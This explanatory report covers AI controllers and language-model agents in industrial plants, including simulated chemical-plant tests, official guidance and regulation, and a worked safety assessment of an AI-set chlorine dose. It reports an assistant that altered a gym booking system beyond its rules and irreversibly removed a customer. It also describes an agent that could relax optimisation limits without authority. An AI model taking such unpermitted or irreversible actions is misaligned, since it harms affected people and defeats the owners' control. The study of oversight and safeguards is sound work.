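However, part of the improvement arose because the simulated plant did not start standby pumps automatically, whereas many real plants have fixed logic that does. Twelve of the scenarios included a failed pump with a working standby. Fixed logic would probably have prevented the shutdowns in the four scenarios where a pump was the only fault, and helped in several others. A fairer comparison would give the plant that logic, or a trained operator, before adding the agent.

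Vyas and Mercangöz stopped the simulated clock while the agents made each decision. The slowest set-up, Mistral 7B with a simulation check, averaged 405 seconds (about 6.8 minutes) per decision. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant shut down 6.9 minutes later, and the monitor needed about two of those minutes to confirm a fault. If the plant had kept running during the decision, that agent's answer would usually have come too late. *From Detection to Action* (2026), on the same kind of agent, also addresses whether agents can find effective corrections within a reasonable time.

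One of the faults resembled RISE's. A pressure sensor on the reactor suddenly began to read 1.2 bar too low, when the normal pressure was 3.0 bar. In a separate test, the monitor confirmed this fault within a minute because the pressure reading no longer fitted the other 41 values it tracked. The monitor detected it with ordinary statistics, not the language model, using the same kind of cross-check as weighing the timber. This fault was much easier to catch than drift because the full error appeared at once. The simulated interlocks used the true pressure, so the faulty sensor could not affect them.

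### An agent that made a leak worse

The most useful failure involved a leak in the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column. With no check on its plans, GPT-5 nano lowered the setpoint for the drum's level. The level controller then drew liquid out faster, adding to the loss from the leak, and an interlock shut the plant down about 13 minutes after the leak began. Without an agent, the plant would have run for 36 minutes.

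Lowering the setpoint was outside A(x), the set of acceptable actions, because the drum was already emptying. The new setpoint was still within the permitted range, and lowering a setpoint can be a sensible response to trouble. With the simulation check in place, the plant instead cut production and drew less from the drum, which kept the drum from running empty before the leak stopped.

The same agent also caused trouble by acting too often. After a gas vent on the reactor gradually lost capacity, the agent repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure setpoint. These changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The drum ran low, and the plant shut down after the original fault had cleared.

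Having the same model check its own plans was not a reliable safeguard. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, adding this check raised the number of shutdowns from nine to eleven, because it let through some harmful plans and blocked some helpful ones. Vyas and Mercangöz note that a model may make the same mistakes in both calls.

The simulation check might perform worse in a real plant than it does in the table, because it started from an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its true state. In a real plant, the simulation would have to start from the sensors' readings. With the drifting moisture sensor in the worked example above, it would start with timber wetter than the real load and could approve another day of drying.

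### Why one run per fault is too few

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent may handle a fault in one run and miss it in the next. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination of model, check and scenario only once. They used the least random setting for the three models they ran on their own computers. This reduces the variation but does not show how the agents would respond to slightly different readings.

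If every scenario had a 35% chance of ending in a shutdown, the number of shutdowns in 20 scenarios would typically fall within about two of seven. The real variation is probably smaller, since some faults almost always ended the same way. Even so, the difference between five and seven shutdowns for GPT-5 nano could easily be chance. The drop from 13 to 7 for Llama 3.2 3B is harder to attribute to chance. However, the rules may not be the only cause, because that set-up may also have differed in how the agent planned.

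The number of runs also matters for the dryer. A model that finds a drifting sensor in one run out of five would miss it in all of three test runs about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Even ten misses in ten runs would be compatible with a detection rate of about a quarter (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Without the number of runs, "no model found the fault" could mean that the models can't find it or that they seldom do.

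But a slow fault also gives an agent many chances to notice it. An agent that checked the dryer every hour for ten days would make 240 checks. If each check had only a 1% chance of catching the drift, independent of the others, the agent would have a 91% chance of catching it at least once. If RISE's agents checked anything like that often, their misses probably had a common cause.

### Missing information, poor reasoning or dangerous tools

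Eriksson's own explanation, which he gave to Elektroniktidningen, is that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see and only as dangerous as what they let it do. The model may also reason badly, so there are three possible explanations for a wrong decision, and each calls for a different repair.

An agent may lack information about what a reading means. In the magazine's example, 50 degrees is normal in a timber dryer but may indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. RISE is working on labels that describe what each sensor measures and its location, unit and reasonable values. AI Sweden's *Semantic data readiness for standardized industrial collaboration* similarly argues that accessible, correct data can still be hard to interpret without context.

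Such labels would prevent many mistakes, but they would not necessarily have exposed the drift, because every reading in the example above had the right unit and a reasonable value. The agent would also need to know that a set of scales weighs the same load, how weight relates to moisture, and how to read the scales. If RISE's agents had no second measurement to compare with the first, they could have found only indirect signs of the drift, such as a longer drying time, even with perfect reasoning.

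The second possible cause is that the agent has the information it needs and still draws the wrong conclusion. The Imperial College tests provide the best evidence for this. In six scenarios where GPT-5 nano had failed, Vyas and Mercangöz gave the agent more information, including an operating manual and descriptions of how the process behaves. The results did not consistently improve, and at best four runs out of twelve avoided a shutdown. In several trials the agents kept proposing to pump more liquid out of the emptying drum, although they had been given its level and the relevant control loops.

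Kim's diagnosis test, in which language models often rejected a specialist tool's correct answer, supports the same conclusion. It is weaker evidence on this question because the models could not know beforehand when the tool was right.

The third possibility is that the tools permit harmful actions. The agent at the leaking drum could do damage because its tool accepted any setpoint within a fixed range. A rule against lowering the setpoint while the level was falling unexpectedly would have blocked that command, much as Shell's new logic at Monaca blocks one valve when another is open. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* and have a separate program check every proposal before it reaches the equipment.

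An optimisation tool can be dangerous in a less obvious way. In *A-CPES*, a proposal for governing agents in energy systems, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that sets up an optimisation problem and finds that no solution satisfies all the limits. If the agent relaxes a limit, it uses authority nobody gave it, and a later check may miss this because it compares the result with the relaxed limit. Zhang and colleagues infer this failure from how such systems work and have not tested it in an experiment.

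The dryer's main problem was that nobody learned of the fault. Limits on actions could not have solved this, because the harmful choice was "do nothing", which appears harmless. Tighter permissions would also not have helped in four of the chemical plant's scenarios, in which the column's cooling failed. None of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant within its limits, so the right decision was to hand the problem to someone with more authority.

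The evidence therefore suggests that poor reasoning was a cause in the chemical plant and that permissive tools let one bad plan through. For the dryer, the published details are not enough to tell whether the models lacked information or reasoned poorly. RISE could find out by repeating the test with a labelled weight reading. If the models then caught the drift, they had lacked information, but if they still missed it until someone told them to compare weight with moisture, the problem was poor reasoning.

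### Whether newer models would do better

All four models that controlled the chemical plant were small, and far stronger ones existed when the results appeared in November 2026. A stronger model would probably diagnose faults better. When the monitor first confirmed a problem, the fixed lookup method ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15, and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18.

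Choosing the right action improved less. GPT-5 mini was also tested with extra information and made the same mistake with the emptying drum. These results come from two small models in one family, tested on a handful of difficult faults, so they cannot show how the best models of late 2026 would perform. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, also rejected correct answers in Kim's test. But that test used a single summary of each run, and a model that can request more data or run its own calculations might do better.

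A stronger model would be most likely to succeed with the dryer if the scales were connected and it could do the weight calculation without prompting, but it could not recover a measurement that nobody took. A short program can compare weight with moisture every hour, so a sawmill has little reason to make a language model the only check. Official guidance already advises against letting these models make safety decisions.

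Few tests have gone beyond a simulator. Zhang and colleagues describe agent systems in energy as rare, and the few prototypes they cite act only on simulated networks. They argue that an owner should decide whether to give an agent more authority based on evidence from rare conditions rather than how many hours it has run, and should retest it whenever its memory or tools change. For a dryer, that would mean adding slow drift to the moisture reading in many simulated loads, at several rates and in both directions, and counting how often the agent raises an alert before the timber is damaged.

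## What governments and standards bodies ask of plant operators

The most detailed official advice on AI in plant control is the voluntary guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published in December 2025. BP, several network and security companies and some Australian infrastructure owners contributed to it. Much of the text concerns attackers, but most of the risks it lists can occur without one.

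### Which of the listed risks need an attacker

The agencies list ten risks of AI in operational technology (OT). The table sorts them by whether they need an attacker.

| Listed risk | Needs an attacker? | How it can lead to a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Someone manipulates the data, the model or its software |
| Data quality | No | The model learns from poor or incomplete records, as BCOOLER's first models did |
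| Model drift | No | The plant moves away from the conditions in the training data |
| Alarm errors | No | False alerts distract operators, who then make mistakes of their own |
| Dependency on AI | No | Operators miss what the AI misses, or forget how to run the plant by hand |
| Reliability | No | The AI chooses badly, or a language model invents a plausible reading |
| Lack of explainability, complexity, interoperability problems | No | Staff find it harder to prevent, diagnose or correct a wrong decision |
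| Regulatory compliance | No | Not a direct cause, though a missing audit trail can hide one |

An attacker can make some of the other risks worse, for example by poisoning training data.

The agencies say their list is incomplete, and it omits two causes that matter in the earlier cases. One is a live sensor that reads wrongly, as at Taum Sauk and in the simulated timber dryer. The other is a badly chosen objective, like that of the pump controller that avoided starts. The list's entry on data quality mainly concerns training data, but elsewhere the agencies advise owners to train staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, which would have helped at Taum Sauk.

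The agencies also give a fictional example of how to assess an AI project. A company wants a model that warns of generator failures 30 days ahead and cuts downtime by 25%. The only risk they name is that false alerts might lead staff to replace equipment too early. They call for "reliable predictive failure detection" but set no limit on missed failures, although a missed failure could cost far more than an early replacement.

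### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and that it can fabricate information that operators then act on.

"Safety" in the guidance means functional safety, so the advice clearly rules out letting a language model decide when to trip a reactor. The advice is less clear about ordinary production commands. A setpoint change is not normally a safety decision, but the one at the leaking drum in the Imperial College tests led to a state where an interlock had to act. An owner could apply the advice to any command that might force an interlock or safety system to respond if sent at the worst moment. That would be stricter than the agencies' wording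 and would rule out many of the commands the Imperial College agents could send.

For other kinds of AI, the agencies recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop, but they do not advise against it altogether. The controllers at Yokkaichi and in Google's cooling plants could therefore be consistent with the guidance if their owners had good reasons and adequate safeguards.

### What to log

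The agencies ask owners to list their AI components and everything that depends on them, and to log each component's inputs and outputs with timestamps. The AI should also have its own identity in the logs, separate from people and other machines. If an agent shares an operator's login, an investigator would struggle to tell which of them took an action, as at Oldsmar, where staff shared one password.

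A log of inputs and outputs can show that a pump controller received a level of 0.39 metres and left the pump running, but not why it did so. To explain the decision, an investigator also needs the model version, any limit that changed the command and, for a controller that compares many options, its predictions for the best few. The guidance does not go into this detail or specify how long owners should keep the logs.

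Storage is rarely a good reason to keep less. BCOOLER's 50 measurements and 12 chosen values, logged every five minutes, come to

62 × 288 = 17,856 numbers a day

At eight bytes each, a year of these numbers takes up about 52 megabytes. Logging every prediction would add up to 720 million numbers a day, or almost six gigabytes, because each decision can involve up to 100,000 options with 25 predictions each. Logging only the chosen action and the closest alternatives would preserve most of the useful evidence.

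Language model agents need fuller logs, which have to include the text the agent read, the results its tools returned, and every command it proposed, even those a check rejected. Rejected commands are also the best early sign of trouble, because they show wrong decisions that caused no harm.

### Testing, fallback and disclosure by suppliers

The agencies recommend that owners test AI in stages. Owners should begin on test infrastructure, where simple simulations allow quick changes, then move to realistic systems that include real control hardware. They should try the AI in production only after sufficient testing there. This resembles the staged introduction at Yokkaichi.

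The guidance sets no pass mark, but it asks owners to identify the states in which the AI fails and to compare its false alarm rate with the rate of real events. The earlier estimate that only one alert in twelve may be real comes from that comparison.

The agencies also recommend continually updating models with new plant data. This can correct model drift, but it can also introduce new mistakes or hide sensor drift. An owner who follows this advice should repeat the tests after each update, using data recorded when the sensors were known to be accurate.

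The agencies also ask owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety limit, but leave the numbers to them. A threshold works only if the measurement behind it can reveal the mistake. In the timber dryer, a rule to hand over when the moisture reading left its normal range would never have triggered, but a rule to hand over when the scales and the moisture sensor disagreed by 0.3 tonnes would have triggered on day three. The plant also needs a fallback, either an ordinary controller, as in BCOOLER's trials, or operators who are still in practice.

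The agencies write that suppliers should tell customers if they find signs that their AI "can provide improper advice or take inappropriate action", in addition to sending the usual notices about security vulnerabilities. This part of the guidance is closest to decision integrity risk because it treats a tendency to choose wrongly as a defect that customers need to know about, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. The agencies also say that owners should ask for details of any AI built into a product, including where the model runs, and for a way to switch the AI off.

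Because the guidance is voluntary, a supplier has to do these things only if the customer puts them in the contract. A large refinery may be able to insist on that, but a small waterworks buying a standard product probably can't.

### What human approval can and cannot catch

The agencies expect human involvement to make plants safer, because operators know the context and can correct the AI's errors. They also expect it to keep operators in practice for emergencies. For AI that only advises, they suggest putting its recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They are more cautious about AI that acts directly, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". Where AI changes the control logic itself, they recommend defining in advance when a person has to step in, such as when a safety threshold is reached or sensors disagree.

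An operator can approve only a limited number of actions. A controller that acts every five minutes, like BCOOLER, makes 288 decisions a day, and approving them at one minute each would take almost five hours. Google's operators had found even following advice too laborious. Phaidra's agent responds within ten seconds, too fast for anyone to usefully approve its actions one by one.

The agencies also warn that people may rely on AI too much. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid wrongly told students to act, most obeyed, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

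These figures show how good an aid must be before it helps. Suppose the aid detects a share D of events, the person always responds to its prompts, and the person notices 59% of the events it misses. Together they do better than the unaided person only if

D + (1 − D) × 0.59 > 0.97, so D > 0.93

A person using an aid that detected 90% of events would do slightly worse than a person working alone. The students were not trained plant operators, and a control room has too many readings for anyone to notice 97% of events unaided, so the detection rate at which an aid starts to help is probably much lower in a real plant. But the experiment shows that adding a person to an AI does not simply add the person's usual performance to the AI's.

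Operators are also likely to over-trust the AI more as they gain experience with it. If it makes one recommendation every 15 minutes and one in 1,000 is wrong, operators see a wrong one about every ten days, after approving roughly 1,000 good ones. An approval step probably catches the most errors in the early months, when operators are still as suspicious as those at Yokkaichi were at first.

Some errors would get past even an attentive approver. To catch a wrong reading like the one at Taum Sauk, the approver needs information the controller lacks, such as a reading from a separate gauge or a direct view of the water. At Monaca, where people misread a correct alarm, a clearer display or an automatic check would have helped more than another approval.

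An owner can measure how well human approval works by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to training simulator exercises and counting how many the operators refuse. Without such a test, a record of 5,000 approvals and no refusals could mean that the AI was always right or that nobody was checking. Human approval is most useful for rare actions with serious consequences, where the operator has time and a second source of information. Fixed limits are more dependable for frequent actions.

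### Guidance on AI agents

A second joint document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), covers AI agents in general. The Australian centre wrote it with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and it appeared on 1 May. New Zealand's cyber security centre describes the document's subject as agents in IT environments (NCSC-NZ, 2026), so a plant owner has to adapt it.

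It sorts the risks into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The behaviour group helps fill the gap the December guidance left on badly chosen objectives. It includes the risk that an agent finds a loophole and does what a user literally asked for in a way the user did not want.

In August 2026 the Australian agency described a real case in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. No attacker was involved and the harm was small, but an agent with access to a plant's setpoints could make the same kind of mistake if its owner asked it to reduce energy use and forgot to mention a limit.

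The Australian agency mainly advises introducing agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks. The agencies' reason is that the combined risks become harder to predict and contain as agents gain authority, according to their conclusion as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Like the December document, this guidance is not binding on plant owners.

### NIST's drafts

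The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* on 21 September 2026, and comments closed on 30 November. The 2023 version by Stouffer, Pease and colleagues remains current until NIST finishes the revision.

In January, NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposed new or expanded advice on AI and machine learning in operational technology (OT). The list of changes published with NIST's draft *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) in September includes network monitoring, asset management and the cloud, but not AI. The draft may still discuss AI, but NIST did not present it as a main change.

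A separate NIST project is more relevant. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) outline a "profile" for AI in critical infrastructure, a version of NIST's general AI framework adapted to one field. They want it to cover predictable behaviour, thorough testing, and systems that fail safely or lose performance gradually. In one of their examples, staff watch a plant monitoring system for changes that take it outside the conditions in which it has been verified, which would address model drift. So far this is a two-page concept note from April 2026 that asks for suggestions. NIST is also revising the general framework, so the basis for the profile may change.

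MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its main incident-response guide. One part would cover cyber security incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. If NIST writes the second part, a security team that finds no intruder will have official advice on what to do next.

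The plans follow a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, uses "SI", for super intelligence, because a presidential order of 29 September told US agencies to use that term for AI (ExecutiveGov, *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*). Searches for newer US guidance may need both terms.

American agencies would need other legal powers to make such advice mandatory for private plants. CISA can issue binding directives, but these apply only to certain federal civilian agencies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*. A September 2026 audit found that, two years after the deadline, only seven of 22 such agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices. An agency without this list would struggle to identify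 which of its devices contain AI.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act creates duties for a limited set of systems. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether or not an attacker is involved, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and make the system resilient to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings.

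The act also makes several of the voluntary recommendations mandatory. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the organisation using one must normally keep the logs for at least six months. The organisation must also assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system. The provider must design the system so that these people can override it and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

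Many AI controllers would fall outside these rules. Chemical plants, refineries and sawmills are not on the infrastructure list, so a European copy of the Yokkaichi controller would not be high-risk on this ground. Even in a waterworks, an AI that saves energy may not count as a safety component. The act's definition includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover an ordinary controller. But its introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and are not necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. A waterworks does need the controller that runs its pumps. Owners can therefore argue either way until regulators or courts settle the point.

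The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027. Owners should check the text in force before relying on that date.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and places most duties on manufacturers. They must design control systems so that errors in the logic do not create dangerous situations. If a machine's behaviour keeps changing as it learns, the risk assessment must consider hazards those changes could create, and the controls must keep the machine within its defined task and space. If a component that changes in this way performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it before sale. The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data on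 their safety decisions and keep it for a year.

These rules address wrong decisions more directly than the security guidance does, but they cover machinery that someone places on the market or puts into service, and they concern danger to people and, in some cases, property or the environment. They may not cover an AI service that an owner later connects to an existing distillation column, and they would not cover a controller that only wastes steam.

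### The international standard for AI and functional safety

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469 in January 2024. It describes how AI can fit into functional safety. It sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety, from AI that makes decisions inside a safety function to AI kept so separate that it cannot affect one. It also distinguishes between AI that engineers can check with existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods exist yet.

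This would be useful to an engineer at Yokkaichi, where the controller is not part of the safety system but its choices can affect how often that system has to act. The technical report therefore gives the engineer a reason to ask about wrong decisions, but a document of that type contains no requirements. Its successor, the three-part ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in draft in 2025 and can contain requirements because it is a technical specification.

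### Who must assess a wrong decision when there is no attacker

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Must anyone assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Published December 2025, voluntary | No, but it recommends doing so |
| Joint guidance on AI agents | Published May 2026, voluntary | No, but it covers unwanted behaviour |
| NIST's guide to OT security | Draft; comments closed on 30 November | No, it is guidance |
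| NIST's profile for critical infrastructure | Concept note from April 2026 | No |
| EU AI Act | In force; high-risk duties postponed | Yes, the provider, for safety components in the listed sectors |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, the manufacturer, if the decision could be dangerous |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024 | No, it contains no requirements |

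Both laws make the manufacturer mainly responsible for the assessment. The manufacturer may know the model well but not the plant. Whether a command is acceptable depends on the state of a particular tank or furnace, which the plant's owner knows better.

### Do existing OT standards suffice?

Some of the agencies' own advice supports the view that plants need no separate rules for AI. The agencies tell owners to integrate AI like any other new OT system and to assess it within their existing risk processes. Plants already have too many overlapping documents, and another could distract from the safeguards that matter.

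Security measures designed to stop attackers can also limit the harm from an AI controller's mistakes. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion article about attackers, argues that buyers should demand evidence that a system is limited in what it can write to the controls and that it operates safely when parts of it fail. A limit that stops an intruder from setting a valve to 100% will also stop an AI controller from doing so by mistake. IEC 62443, the main international series of security standards for operational technology, covers accidental misuse in its lowest security level and requires control systems to validate their inputs.

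But these standards mostly deal with whether a command or reading is genuine and permitted. A moisture reading that is five points too high is still within its normal range, so it would pass an ordinary validity check. IEC 62443 also calls for outputs to go to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation, but this would not help if the controller appeared to be working normally. In October 2026, the US National Security Agency recommended a "zero trust" approach for military and defence OT. This approach continuously verifies users, devices and communications, but the learned controller in the dry pump example would pass all of those checks.

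The safety standard IEC 61511 already treats a failure of the ordinary controls, whatever its cause, as something that could start an accident. In the United States, OSHA's process safety rule requires plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals to analyse what happens if their controls fail. Neither was written with AI in mind, but an owner who applies them properly to an AI controller has to consider its wrong decisions.

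Existing safety rules cover most of what is needed for decisions that could injure people, and a new AI standard would mainly help with testing. Security standards alone are not enough. When a decision endangers nobody, the rules leave most of the assessment to the owner, who bears most of the cost of a wrong decision and so has good reason to do the assessment without being required to.

A rule does not guarantee a good assessment. Shell had analysed the backflow hazard at Monaca and relied on safeguards that did not work on the day. A team can make the same mistake with an AI controller if it assumes that the AI will choose sensibly. It would do better to assume that the AI may send any command its permissions allow, at the worst possible moment, and then check what would prevent an accident.

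## Assessing an AI-controlled dosing pump step by step

An owner can look for an AI controller's possible wrong decisions before connecting it to live equipment. The waterworks in this example and its numbers are invented, but safety engineers already use the methods.

The works treats 1,000 cubic metres of river water an hour. A small pump adds sodium hypochlorite, the chemical in household bleach, to kill germs. The usual dose is 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre of water (mg/L). The water then spends 30 minutes in a tank so the chlorine can work, and flows to the town.

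An AI trained on three years of the works' records sets the dose. Every five minutes it reads the flow, temperature and cloudiness of the river water, and the chlorine level from an analyser at the start of the tank. It then sends a dose setpoint to the ordinary control system, which calculates the pump speed needed.

The owner wants to prevent two hazards: water leaving the works with more than 5 mg/L of chlorine, and water leaving with too little chlorine to kill germs. Three safeguards protect against an overdose:

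- **Dose limit:** the ordinary control system refuses any setpoint above 4 mg/L.
- **Alarm:** at a reading of 4 mg/L an alarm sounds, and an operator has less than half an hour to act before the water leaves the tank.
- **Trip:** at 5 mg/L a separate safety system, with its own analyser halfway along the tank, stops the pump and closes the outlet.

The owner will accept at most one overdose accident in 10,000 years.

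### Every decision the AI can make or influence

The assessment starts with a list of the AI's decisions. Koelemij argues that risk comes from an AI's authority rather than its capability, and suggests asking what the AI can change, under which conditions, and how directly its decisions affect the process.

| Decision | Who or what acts on it | What a wrong decision could do |
|---|---|---|
| Set a new dose | The pump, within seconds | Add too much or too little chlorine |
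| Leave the dose alone | Nothing changes | Miss a change in the river |
| Disregard a reading as faulty | The AI's own next calculation | Hide a real overdose |
| Raise an alert or stay silent | Operators | Distract them or leave them unaware |
| Recommend when to clean the analyser | Maintenance staff | Let the readings drift |
| Forecast how much chemical to order | Purchasing staff | Empty the chemical tank, or fill it with stock that weakens before use |

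The last two look like office work, but they can change what the pump delivers weeks later.

The list should also include anything the AI has permission to do but is not supposed to do. If its account can change the 4 mg/L limit, that limit is not a safeguard against the AI. Koelemij says AI should not have permission to change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards.

Few organisations seem to have such a list. In the Nozomi Networks survey mentioned earlier, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped and reviewed such decisions. Takepoint Research conducted the survey, with the security vendor BlastWave and the publication Industrial Cyber as co-sponsors, and the announcement gives no sample size. The survey was about AI for OT security, so some respondents may have had no AI that could affect a physical process, and so nothing to map. The share who said testing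 had made them very confident in their protections for AI tools was also low, at 7.6%.

### Four ways a dose command can be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous commands, including those that equipment sends when nothing has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded, its sensors falsely signalled a landing, so the software switched off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

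An STPA team first names the losses and hazards it wants to prevent. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Next, it lists the unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. Finally, it looks for the causes of those actions.

In the symbols used for the dry pump, the context is part of the true state x, and an unsafe control action lies outside A(x). The list therefore gives the owner a partial description of A(x) before anything goes wrong.

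Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types:

| Type | Example at the waterworks | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The AI does not raise the dose while a storm washes mud into the river | Too little chlorine |
| Given wrongly | The AI sets 8 mg/L while clear water needs 2 | Too much |
| Mistimed | The AI raises the dose 40 minutes after muddy water arrives | Too little |
| Wrong duration | The AI keeps a high storm dose for hours after the water clears | Too much |

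They write that these four types are provably complete. A dose that is too large, too small or changed in the wrong direction counts as "given wrongly". Each entry must also state the context, because a dose of 4 mg/L may be right during a storm but wrong the next morning.

The dose limit would block the 8 mg/L command, but Leveson and Thomas would keep that entry on the list because safeguards can fail. Keeping it also lets the team see what the limit is meant to prevent if somebody later proposes raising it.

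The team should ask the same four questions about the safeguards. A trip that stopped only the pump would end the overdose, but untreated water would then follow the overdosed water into the town, so this trip also closes the outlet.

To find causes, the team goes round the control loop. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted this step for AI. They provide prompts about the controller's algorithm, its internal picture of the process, the process itself, and the sensors and actuators. For an overdose, the prompts might lead to these causes:

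- The AI's objective penalises a low chlorine reading much more than a high one.
- The training records include no summer with as much algae as this one.
- Dirt on the analyser makes it read low.
- A technician has fitted a larger pump head, so the pump delivers more than the control system calculates.

The prompts cover a simple system with a single controller, which suits this works but not a plant where several agents affect each other.

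Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods found, as well as others. Leveson developed the method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. STPA also doesn't estimate how often a scenario will occur.

### What a hazard and operability study adds

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the equipment. For each section of pipe, a team combines guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", with quantities such as flow or concentration to identify possible deviations. It then asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. This can reveal dangers that don't begin with a command.

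"No flow" in the water main is a good example. At the usual dose the pump adds 2 kilograms of chlorine an hour. Suppose the water stops but the flow meter sticks at its last reading, so the pump runs for another ten minutes. It adds 333 grams of chlorine to the 10 cubic metres of still water in the pipe:

333 g / 10 m³ ≈ 33 mg/L

This is more than six times the 5 mg/L maximum, but the dose setpoint stayed at 2 mg/L, so the dose limit would not block anything.

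"More flow" of the chemical can happen even with the pump switched off. If the pressure in the water main falls, hypochlorite may siphon through the stopped pump. The trip would close the outlet, but the chemical would keep collecting in the tank. The solution is an anti-siphon valve rather than a better AI.

"Less concentration" affects the AI indirectly. Hypochlorite weakens in storage, especially in warm weather. If it loses 30% of its strength, the AI has to request about 2.9 mg/L to deliver 2 mg/L. When a lorry refills the tank with fresh solution, the same setpoint delivers 2.9 mg/L until the AI corrects it. STPA could also find this case, but a team that examines the chemical tank is more likely to think of it.

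The two methods work best together here. "Wrong setpoint" is only one of many causes on the HAZOP worksheet, so the worksheet may include little about why an AI would choose a bad dose.

### How often an overdose could reach the town

Layer of protection analysis estimates how often an accident will happen. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, a 2025 paper, describes the calculation. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) starts with the frequency of the event that begins the accident and multiplies it by the probability that each protection layer fails:

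accident frequency = f × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Suppose the AI sends one seriously excessive setpoint in ten years. The dose limit fails one time in 10, the operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm one time in 10, and the trip fails one time in 100:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

This is one accident in 100,000 years, ten times better than the owner requires.

The result depends on the layers being independent of each other and of the AI's error. But the alarm uses the same analyser as the AI. If dirt makes that analyser read low, the AI adds too much chlorine and the alarm stays silent. A cautious team therefore gives the alarm no credit. If the AI also makes a serious error every year, the result becomes

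1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

or one accident in 1,000 years, which fails the owner's target by a factor of ten. Nothing about the pump, limit or trip has changed.

Giving the alarm no credit may be too strict, because it could still work when the AI chooses a wrong action from an accurate reading. If the analyser caused half of the AI's errors, the alarm would fail to prevent 55% of them, and the estimate would be about one accident every 1,800 years. The owner would still need to improve the safeguards.

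| Assumptions | One accident in |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 100,000 years |
| AI errs every year | 10,000 years |
| Alarm gets no credit | 10,000 years |
| AI errs every year and alarm gets no credit | 1,000 years |
| The same, and the trip also shares the analyser | 10 years |

The last row shows why the trip has its own analyser.

A small shared weakness can matter even when each safeguard has its own instruments. Suppose one electrical fault has a 0.5% chance of disabling both the alarm and the trip when they are needed. Their individual failure rates stay at one in 10 and one in 100, but the chance that both fail rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. The estimated accident frequency then rises from one in 100,000 years to one in about 18,000 years.

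Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, similarly warns that safety at the Large Hadron Collider cannot in general be reduced to a few independent limits, partly because one cause can produce several failures. Where such links between failures matter, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* recommends a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures can cause the accident and accounts correctly for shared parts.

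Real studies often get this wrong. After the 2005 explosion at Buncefield in England, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined seven studies of fuel tanks in detail in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. The studies treated dependencies inconsistently, and most used unsuitable or very uncertain data. Most also did not test how different assumptions would change the result, which the table above does.

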